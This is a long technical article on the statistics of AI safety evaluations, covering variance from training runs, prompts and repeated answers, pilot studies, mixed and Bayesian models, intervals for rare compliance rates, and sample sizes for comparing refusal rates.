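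The intervals for 2.93 and 2.43 overlap (2.31 to 3.45 and 2.09 to 2.75), and the data do not establish that base models vary more than post-training seeds do. Two base models with one seed each would still be the more precise design unless the post-training variance is more than twice the base-model variance, because a second base model adds a new draw from both sources of variance. Whether that justifies another pretraining run depends on the costs, which a later section covers.

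The choice of prompts matters much less here. Among the 1-billion-parameter models from the main data recipe, the variance of the rates across prompts averaged 0.122. If the 3,212 prompts were independent, the usual standard error would be √(0.122/3,212), or 0.6 percentage points, less than a fifth of the error from using a single model. In line with this, ranking two recipes by one model each reversed the order of their six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

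All these figures use WildGuard's labels, and WildGuard misses many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% with its labels and fell to 27.8% after the team adjusted it using human-labelled answers. The adjustment roughly halves every recipe's rate, so it would also roughly halve the 3.44 points.

### From small models to large ones

The pretraining run seems to affect which jailbreaks work at more than one model size. On the main data recipe, sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The increases at the two smaller sizes are statistically indistinguishable, and three sizes that span a factor of seven provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the study at those sizes would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite work by Madaan and colleagues, who pretrained ten models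 with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each.

The standard error in percentage points is even less likely to carry over. The 1-billion-parameter models failed to refuse a large share of the jailbreaks, so their rates could rise or fall by many points. Training runs of a model that complies with 1% of requests probably differ by much less than 3 points, although they could still differ greatly in relative terms. The small models were also trained without the reinforcement learning that developers usually add at the end of post-training.

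The DeepSeek results show that larger models do vary between fine-tuning runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse more selectively. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). These are maximums over several training recipes and up to 12 passes through the data, so a typical difference would be smaller. None of these studies of larger models repeated the pretraining, so the base-model component of the variance is still unmeasured at that scale.

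### Three studies that repeated their fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two datasets of ordinary questions and answers. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, after four passes through one dataset.

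Part of that range is answer noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, answer noise alone has a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, and five such draws would span 4.6 points on average. The range of 9 points is about twice that, though it is also the widest of many. Fine-tuning on harmless data increased harmfulness substantially in every combination of model and dataset, so the main result did not depend on the seed. The comparison of temperatures was less reliable. For the Llama models, a higher temperature gave a higher average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who used one seed could have concluded the opposite.

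In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) withdrew all five of their conclusions about how best to train models to reason in Greek after repeating one training run. They trained a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The three runs had average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 across tests of mathematics, common sense and logic. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been interpreting.

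They describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error for a test of this size, which they give as ±3.4 points, but this compares a range with a margin of error, which are different measures of spread. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error from the choice of items is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs is about 2.5 times as large. Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of that standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The interval also assumes normally distributed scores, but two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure. In the bad run, the model left out the required final line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

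This test measured accuracy, so an evaluator should not use its figure for a safety score. Even within the study, the variation between runs depended on the measure. For example, when the question was in Greek, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek in all three runs.

On a very small test, random variation in a model's answers can look like a difference between training runs. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence against people who fine-tune a model to remove its safety training. They trained and attacked Llama-2-7B twice with identical settings and no fixed seed. After the attack, one model refused two of ten harmful prompts and the other refused four. If both models had a 30% chance of refusing each prompt, their totals would still differ by at least two about 46% of the time, so these results don't show that the two training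 runs produced models with different refusal rates.

The two runs show that the study could not rank its defences. A combined safety score was 72.0 for one run and 81.0 for the other, while the best competing method scored 82.0. Akram and colleagues report this and do not use the score to rank methods.

### Runs and items are separate sources of error

Wang has two objections to judging results by the spread between training seeds. One is that the models usually answer the same items, so their spread, like the spread between reruns, does not include the error due to the choice of items. With the components above, using 12 base models would reduce the error due to training to 1.0 point, but if the test had only 100 prompts, the error due to the choice of prompts would still be about 3 points.

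The other objection is that the spread between seeds doesn't by itself determine whether a difference is statistically significant, because two models trained by the same method can really differ. For example, a seed can cause training to fail completely, and a statistical test based on items would correctly find a highly significant difference between that model and a successful one. Wang applied such a test to pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than the 5% expected by chance on a benchmark labelled "nq", and fewer did on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark.

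This objection is right about comparisons of two particular models, where a difference counts as real whatever caused it. But seeds still matter for claims about a method. If two models trained with the same method differ significantly, one model per method is not enough to compare methods.

An evaluator cannot obtain the training component by treating training seeds like repeated answers. Wang notes that sampling seeds act separately on each item, so their effect on the average shrinks as items are added, while a training seed moves many items together. In data from Chang and colleagues, about 16% of the variance between prompts in one model's rates is specific to its pretraining run. If those effects were independent from prompt to prompt, they would nearly cancel over 3,212 prompts and leave a standard deviation of about 0.25 points in the average, but the measured value for base models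 was 2.7 points.

The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues accounts for runs and items together. In its simplest form, the evaluator

1. draws R training runs at random from the R available, allowing repeats;
2. draws N items from the N available in the same way;
3. averages the scores of those runs on those items; and
4. repeats this several thousand times and takes the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

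The bootstrap does not make up for a lack of runs. Three runs can form only ten different samples, and the bootstrap estimate of training variance is on average two thirds of the true value. Clustered standard errors are too small with few clusters for the same reason.

### When only one model exists

A developer about to release a model needs to know how safe that particular model is, so they can evaluate it alone and leave variation between training runs out of the confidence interval. If the developer retrains the model, the old result doesn't automatically apply to the new one, even if the data and settings are the same.

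The same interval is too narrow for a claim about training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which ranks eight open models by their susceptibility to emergent misalignment, uses one training seed per result. It states that its intervals come from resampling items only and are a lower bound on the total uncertainty. Its ranking holds for the fine-tuned models it tested, but other seeds could change the order. With one model per method, an evaluator can report that the model trained with method A complied less often than the one trained with method B, but cannot attribute the difference to the methods.

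A developer with one base model can often repeat the post-training. This supports an intermediate claim about how a kind of safety training affects that base model. It also makes comparisons more precise because, as Sellam and colleagues note, two methods applied to the same pretrained model share the random variation from its pretraining. With the variance components above, the difference between two methods has a standard error of √(2 × 11.83), or 4.9 points, if each method starts from a different base model. The standard error falls to √(2 × 4.33), or 2.9 points, if both methods start from the same base model and that model affects the score equally under both. Such an equal effect is doubtful, given how much changing the safety data altered which jailbreaks worked on models with the same base.

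An evaluator who cannot do more training runs can still calculate how much variation between runs would overturn a result. Suppose that single models from two methods differ by 3 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points from the items. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs, the full standard error is √(0.8² + 2σ²), and the difference stops being significant at the 5% level once σ exceeds about 0.9 points. Chang and colleagues' models varied by more than that, even if the 3.44 points are halved to allow for the judge's errors. To attribute the 3-point difference to the methods, the evaluator would need evidence that their training runs are considerably more consistent than those of Chang and colleagues.

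## Estimating the components from a pilot and from small samples

Planning an evaluation requires variance components that nobody knows exactly, so an evaluator usually estimates them from a pilot. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a model five times each, and 50 of the 500 answers comply:

| Compliant answers out of 5 | Requests | Item mean | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
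| 0 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The last column is the sample variance of the five yes/no scores, with K − 1 as the divisor. For one compliant answer in five, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4 = 0.20. Its average over all 100 requests is 0.075, and the variance of the 100 item means is 0.030.

### Subtracting the answer noise

The figure of 0.030 overstates how much the requests differ, because it includes a fifth of the answer noise. The correction is the one that Feng and colleagues applied to wordings:

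$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{item}} = 0.030 - \frac{0.075}{5} = 0.015$$

Without the subtraction, the estimate would be twice as large. Adding items doesn't fix this, because every item mean contains the same amount of noise. Wang checked the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by estimating the variance between problems of the difference between two models. Wang used 1,000 answers per problem from each model to approximate the true value. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even for samples of 2,000 problems.

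Separating the variance components matters only if the main evaluation will use a different number of answers per item than the pilot. If it also uses five, the evaluator can plan with 0.030 directly. If it uses 20, the variance per item should be 0.015 + 0.075/20, or 0.019. Using the uncorrected 0.030 in place of 0.015 would give 0.034.

The estimate of 0.015 has a standard error of about 0.006 because it depends heavily on the few requests with high compliance rates. Removing the one request with four compliant answers lowers the estimate to 0.011.

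### Negative estimates

The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, even though a true variance can't be negative. In another pilot, the variance of the item means might be 0.012 and the within-item variance 0.080, so the estimate would be 0.012 − 0.080/5 = −0.004. This can happen because both inputs are estimates, and by chance the item means can vary less than noise alone would make them vary on average.

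A component can therefore be positive even when its estimate is negative. Suppose an evaluator tests three wordings that affect the score, and the noise in each wording's average has the same variance as the true wording effects. If the noise and the effects are both normally distributed, the estimate will be negative in 39% of pilots. With ten wordings, it will be negative in 12%.

Many programs replace a negative variance estimate with zero. An evaluator who plans with that zero will conclude that one wording is enough. It is safer to plan with the upper end of an interval for the component. When averaging estimates from several pilots, it is better to keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high.

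### Whole-run averages waste information

An evaluator could also measure answer noise by running the whole evaluation several times and taking the variance of the overall scores. Wang compares this with the item-level calculation in a simulation of 100 items with five answers per item, each with a 50% chance of being correct. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but over 10,000 repetitions the variance of the run-level estimate was about 500 times that of the item-level estimate. The standard error is 71% of the true value for the run-level estimate and 3% for the item-level estimate.

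Five overall scores provide four degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the variance), while 100 items with five answers each provide 400. The rest of the advantage is specific to a 50% success rate, at which the variance of a yes/no score is unusually easy to estimate. If every item had a 10% rate, the ratio would be about 34 instead of 500, which is still a large gain from data the evaluator already has.

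The item-level calculation doesn't work for training runs or for the main effects of wordings and judges, which shift many items together. The precision of those estimates depends on how many runs, wordings or judges the evaluator tests.

### Components with few levels

If the effects of L levels are normally distributed and s² is their sample variance, a 95% interval for the true variance is

$$\frac{(L-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}} \;\le\; \sigma^2 \;\le\; \frac{(L-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}$$

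where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives the limits as multiples of the estimate. The last column is a cautious value for planning, which the true variance would exceed in only one pilot out of five.

| Levels | 95% interval for the variance | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Cautious value for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
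| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 | 0.84 to 1.2 | 1.2 |

With only three wordings, we can learn almost nothing about the size of the wording component, except that it probably isn't far below the estimate. The estimate falls below the component's true value 63% of the time.

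Suppose five training runs have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The interval for the true standard deviation is 1.2 to 5.7 points, and the cautious value is 2 × √2.4, or 3.1 points. Using the cautious value, a plan with four training runs would have a standard error from training of 1.6 points instead of 1.0.

These intervals are too narrow when the levels' averages are noisy or when the effects are far from normal, for example because a training run occasionally fails. If the evaluator can't add more levels, a published component from a similar evaluation can at least show whether the estimate is plausible.

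### How large a pilot should be

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well pilots predict the precision of real evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates with many variants each. The standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

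Qiu estimated the components from a pilot, used them to predict the ratio between the two standard deviations, and compared the prediction with the ratio on other questions. With six original questions in the pilot, 90% of the errors were between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, the range was −11% to +16%, and using 24 gave little further improvement. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

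A ratio is easier to predict than a variance component, though. With 15 questions, the pilot's estimates of the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.85. Over that range, the square root of the design effect for clusters of ten rises only from 2.6 to 2.9. Fifteen questions may therefore be enough to choose between designs but too few to predict the standard error itself as precisely.

Existing evaluation results can serve as a pilot. Qiu used public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, to plan 40-task evaluations. For tasks from two repositories, the results of three earlier AI systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical other system with a median error of 1%. Individual systems varied more, with intraclass correlations from 0.007 to 0.073. A developer can plan with item-level results from older models, but should re-estimate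 the components once the new model's results are in.

A pilot can use more answers than it saves. Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 answers, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so it would reduce the total only if the evaluator reused the estimates.

Qiu's predictions were off by 13% to 35% without a correction for the total number of sources. Drawing 40 of 85 templates produces less sampling variance than drawing 40 from an unlimited supply. The correction is appropriate for a claim about the existing pool, but not for a claim about all similar requests.

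### Linear mixed models

Subtracting by hand works when there is one factor and every item has the same number of answers. If a pilot crosses items with wordings and judges, or some answers are missing, a mixed model is more practical. This is a regression with both fixed and random effects, and it estimates the variance of each random effect.

*The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, an article about defence testing, describes the simplest mixed-effects model, the random intercept model, in which each group of observations deviates from the overall average by its own random amount. In a field test lasting a few days, this model can account for differences between days and still support conclusions about other days. In an AI evaluation, the groups are usually items. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits models with a random intercept for each prompt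 to results that include two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. A model with only this random effect assumes that changing the test conditions affects every prompt equally. To estimate interactions, such as item by judge, the evaluator has to add a random effect for each interaction.

The usual way to fit a linear mixed model is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the estimated averages as the true ones, which makes the variance estimates too small. If three wordings score 8%, 10% and 12%, the squared deviations from their average add up to 8. Maximum likelihood divides by three and gives a variance of 2.7, while REML divides by two, because the average is itself an estimate, and gives 4. In a balanced pilot like the one above, REML gives the same answer as subtraction, except that it gives zero when subtraction gives a negative variance.

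A linear model of yes/no scores gives components on the probability scale, which the planning formulas need. However, it assumes that answer noise is equally large for every item. This assumption fails in the pilot, where 68 requests showed no noise. The components are still reasonable in a balanced design, but the intervals that software prints for them are unreliable.

### Models on the log-odds scale

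A generalized linear mixed model with a logit link treats each answer as a yes/no draw whose log-odds depend on the item:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + a_i, \qquad a_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

This keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100% and makes the answer noise depend on the rate, as it should. Keller and colleagues, who wrote the NIST report on 22 language models introduced in the first section, recommend statistical models of this kind. On GPQA-Diamond, these models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

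NIST notes that the extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check. In a refusal test, the distribution of item effects is hard to check at the low end. A request that gets no compliant answers in five attempts could have a compliance rate of 1% or 0.001%, and the statistical model's estimate of that rate depends largely on the assumption that item effects are normally distributed.

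The statistical models also show differences between tasks with similar average scores. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the penguin task, but the questions in that task differed more from one another. Collecting repeated answers would therefore help more on the fallacies task, and adding new questions would help more on the penguin task.

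Variance shares from a logit model can't go straight into a planning formula. Suppose the log-odds of compliance vary between requests with a standard deviation of 1. By convention, the randomness of a yes/no answer has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, on this scale. Items then account for 1/4.29, or 23%, of the variance at any compliance rate. On the probability scale, the share depends on the rate:

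| Compliance rate of a typical request | Rate if the log-odds rise by 1 | Items' share, log-odds scale | Items' share, probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 23% | 2% |

The same step in log-odds changes the rate by 23 points in one case and by less than 2 in the other. This is why Messing's item-by-judge share for AILuminate depended so much on the scale. To use a fitted model for planning, the evaluator can simulate many item effects, convert each to a probability, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. The simulation also gives the average compliance rate, which the model's intercept does not. When a typical request has a rate of 1%, the average in this example is 1.6%, because a few requests have much higher rates.

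### Partial pooling and priors

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such analyses, fits hierarchical Bayesian regressions in which answers are grouped by item, items by subject area, and areas by model. It gives a probability distribution for each quantity, including the variance components, instead of a single estimate.

Hierarchical models use partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has little data. In the pilot above, the request with the fewest refusals complied four times in five. For a less extreme request, with three compliant answers, its own data suggest a rate of 60%, while the average over all requests is 10%. Partial pooling weights the request's own data by

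$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answer}}/K} = \frac{0.015}{0.015 + 0.075/5} = 0.5$$

The pooled estimate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%. A request with no compliant answers gets 5% instead of 0%. With 20 answers per request, the weight on the request's own rate would rise to 0.8. HiBayES pools on the log-odds scale, so its arithmetic is more complicated, but the estimates move in the same direction.

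How far they move depends on the standard deviation between groups. A Bayesian model also needs a prior for this standard deviation, a distribution describing what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. Some examples in HiBayES use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation is below 0.2. If the average compliance rate is 10%, an increase of 0.2 in log-odds raises it only to about 12%.

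Such a prior can strongly affect the estimates from a small pilot. Suppose one hazard category has 6 compliant answers out of 20 and the overall rate is 10%. The most probable rate for that category is 10.4% if the standard deviation between categories is 0.1, and about 25% if it is 1. Three categories or wordings provide little evidence about which standard deviation is right, so the estimate depends largely on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating a prior openly lets others criticize it. An evaluator can also refit the model with a wider prior and check whether the plan changes.

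With plenty of data, the Bayesian and usual methods give almost the same intervals. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and their Bayesian 95% intervals were 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The usual 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the usual standard errors are much narrower, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval.

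Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is risky when data are scarce. It requires one model's interval to lie entirely inside the other's. If one model complies with 100 of 1,000 requests and another with 2 of 20, they would count as equivalent under the rule, although the second model's rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

The framework is more useful for agent tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for AI agents. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, predicted the results better than one without this extra variation.

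### Intervals for small evaluations

A small number of items also makes the usual interval for the main evaluation's score unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and true success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

For a safety test the problem is worse, because compliance rates are usually close to zero. If the true rate is 2% and the test has 100 requests, 13% of evaluations find no compliant answer. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In this case, the usual interval has a coverage of 87%. The Wilson interval has a coverage of 95%. Its limits are

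$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The Wilson interval contains every rate p from which the observed rate differs by at most 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at p instead of at the observed rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand. For 50 requests:

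| Compliant answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| 2 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 1.2% to 13.5% |

For clustered items, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with a term for clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Their simulation favours that model because they drew the true values from the model's own priors, which guarantees correct coverage on average. The results were still mostly favourable in further tests with other distributions. The simulated clustering was also strong, with a median intraclass correlation of about 0.59, and the clustered standard error they tested lacked the corrections for few clusters, which would probably have brought its coverage closer to the Bayesian model's.

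*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses a method based on the type of data and the sample size. Arawjo based the defaults on simulations with 15 to 100 items, using both artificial scores and samples from real benchmark results. The default is the Wilson interval for a single rate and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two models on the same yes/no items. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

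Both studies warn against using the ordinary bootstrap for small samples, though evaluators often choose it when they don't want to assume a normal distribution. In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes/no scores, no bootstrap interval reached its intended coverage, even with 100 items.

Bowyer and colleagues give intervals for as few as three items, while evalstats reports no statistics below 15, a limit Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. For 0 compliant answers out of 3, the Wilson interval is 0% to 56%, which is valid but of little use for deciding whether to release a model.

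The package can also correct for a biased judge, using a random sample of answers that people have labelled. It adjusts the judge's average by the average difference between human and judge labels in that sample, and includes the uncertainty of the adjustment in the interval. In one demonstration, a panel of six judge models scored student essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with human raters was "substantial" by a common standard (a weighted kappa of 0.66), and its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Neither the human scores (p = 0.47) nor the corrected analysis (p = 0.31) showed a significant difference.

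Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for repeated answers. Until they are validated, evaluators can use the Wilson formula with N set to the equivalent number of independent answers. In the pilot, the variance of the average is 0.030/100, the same as for 300 independent answers at a rate of 10%. With N = 300, the interval is 7.1% to 13.9%. If no answer complies, there is no variance to estimate, and the cautious choice is to use the number of requests as N.

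Miller's advice to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, with a clustered standard error for related items, works for large evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of items but decline to name a minimum. For yes/no scores, the expected number of compliant answers matters as much as the number of items. If 52 of 876 requests get a compliant answer, Miller's method gives an interval of 4.4% to 7.5%, and the Wilson method gives 4.6% to 7.7%. Either interval is adequate if the requests are independent.

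## How large a difference the evaluation can detect

With variance components from a pilot, an evaluator can calculate power before paying for the main evaluation. The calculation starts from the standard error that the planned comparison would have. Suppose models A and B answer the same N items, with K_A and K_B answers per item. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between their scores as

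$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{N}}$$

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' item means. The other two terms are the models' average answer variances, each divided by the number of answers per item.

### From standard error to sample size

At the 5% level, a test declares a difference when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed difference varies around δ. When δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test detects it only half the time. For 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In general, for a false-positive rate α and a false-negative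 rate β,

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{N}}$$

Solving for N gives the sample size:

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Since δ is squared, halving the difference to be detected takes four times as many items.

Miller's first example assumes ω² = 1/9 and no answer noise, as when the scores are token probabilities. Detecting a 3-percentage-point difference with 80% power then requires 2.80² × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 questions. Miller concludes from this that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

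The formula is correct, but the value of 1/9 for ω² is a mistake. Miller assumes that both models' item means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between models. This gives ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so 727 items are enough. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3.

The second example fixes N at 198 and adds answer noise of 1/6 for each model. With ω² = 1/9, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points in Miller's figures (13.3 to 7.6 with normal rounding), and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points. With ω² = 1/12, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers it from 12.9 to 6.8 points. With either value of ω², an evaluator with 198 items could not reliably detect a 5-point difference, however many answers the models gave.

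For related prompts, Miller changes only ω² and the two answer variances in the formula, replacing them with clustered versions that add the products of deviations for all pairs of prompts in the same cluster. An evaluator who estimates these quantities from part of an earlier test should sample whole clusters. When clusters are of equal size, the adjustment multiplies N by the design effect, using the intraclass correlation of the *differences* between the models. This correlation can be lower than that of one model's scores, because a scenario's difficulty cancels out when it affects both models equally. If the correlation of the differences is 0.3 and each scenario has 20 paraphrases, N rises from 969 items to about 6,500 prompts from 325 scenarios.

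The formula covers one wording, one judge and one training run per model. A claim about other wordings, judges or training runs needs extra variance terms, which adding items doesn't reduce. For example, suppose judges vary in how much they favour model A over model B, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With a single judge, the minimum detectable effect for a claim about judges in general can't fall below 2.8 points.

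### Comparing models on the same items

Using the same items for both models usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 harmful requests once:

| | B complies | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 30 | 20 |
| **A refuses** | 5 | 445 |

Model A complies with 10% of the 500 requests and model B with 7%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of √((0.0900 + 0.0651)/500), or 1.76 points, and the 3-point difference is not significant (z = 1.7). However, the models agree on 475 requests, which contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty of the difference. The variance of the paired differences is the share of requests on which the models disagree minus the squared difference between their scores, which is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491. Using this variance lowers the standard error to 0.99 points and raises z to 3.0.

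McNemar's test uses only the 25 disagreements. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 20 or more going against model A would be 0.2%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact one-sided version of this test to check whether a model has deteriorated, for instance after engineers compress it to make it cheaper to run.

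In terms of variance components, pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' item means. It helps when the same requests are hard for both models to refuse. Readers of a published evaluation can't do the paired calculation from two scores and their standard errors alone. They need the item-level results or at least the correlation between the models' scores, which Miller recommends reporting.

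Pairing does not reduce answer noise, because two models' random choices on the same item are independent. It therefore helps little when each model answers each item only once and answer noise makes up most of the variance.

### Measured noise in paired comparisons

Wang (December 2025, revised 2026) measured how large these sources are, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls answer noise "prediction noise", variation from the choice of items "data noise", and the two combined "total noise". In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, for example, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error.

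The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

The table shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It gives the smallest observed difference, in percentage points, that would be significant at the 5% level for models with about 50% accuracy. The last column repeats the calculation for 500 requests in the Beta case from the section on repeated answers, where both models comply about 10% of the time. That column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' item means, and its averages use ten answers per item.

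| Comparison | HumanEval (Wang) | Beta case |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 11 | 3.7 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 | 1.9 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 8 | 3.5 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 | 1.3 |

In the Beta case, pairing alone barely lowers the threshold, because answer noise makes up most of the variance. Once averaging has reduced that noise, pairing lowers the threshold by nearly a third. These thresholds are for significance, and 80% power requires multiplying them by 2.80/1.96, or 1.43. The HumanEval thresholds then range from 16 points down to between 3 and 6.

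In a second example, Wang uses the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training, both started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. Pairing gave a z-score of 1.7 with one answer per task, and averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That gain is about what the variance formula predicts. Wang puts the data standard error at a sixth of the prediction standard error, so averaging five results should cut the total standard error by a factor of 2.1. However, the averaged score describes a stretch of training, so it doesn't show which individual checkpoint is better.

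Wang also offers a rule of thumb for planning with one answer per item, which is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Under this rule, the sum of the variances in the formula would be about 0.09 for a compliance rate near 10%, so 785 items would give 80% power to detect a difference of 3 points. The rule failed on multiple-choice tests where models scored close to chance.

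All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and Wang leaves open whether the findings hold for other evaluations. The jailbreak results of Chang and colleagues allow a rough check. In their 1-billion-parameter models, about half of the variance in a single label came from differences between prompts (0.12) and half from answer noise (0.13). For two models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the corrected correlation across prompts was about 0.81. The paired item variance is then 2 × 0.12 × (1 − 0.81), or about 0.05, and the paired answer variance is 2 × 0.13, or 0.26. Answer noise is again the larger part, but these models were small, closely related and complied with a large share of the prompts, so the result could differ for two well-defended models from different developers.

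Wang points out that averaging enough answers can make a difference statistically significant even when it hardly matters. This would happen if model A were right 60% of the time on each of 100 questions and model B 61%. An evaluator therefore has to decide separately how large a difference would be important.

### Rare harms

Safety evaluations often compare rates near zero, where even a halving is a small difference in percentage points. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts it would take to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. If each model answers its own independent sample of prompts, the variances of the two yes/no scores are 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975. The number of prompts per model is

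$$N = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{0.0099 + 0.004975}{0.005^2} = 595\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$$

A one-sided test, which can detect only a decrease, uses z_α = 1.645. With 80% power, it needs 595 × 2.486², or 3,679, prompts per model. A two-sided test uses 1.96 and needs 4,670 prompts per model.

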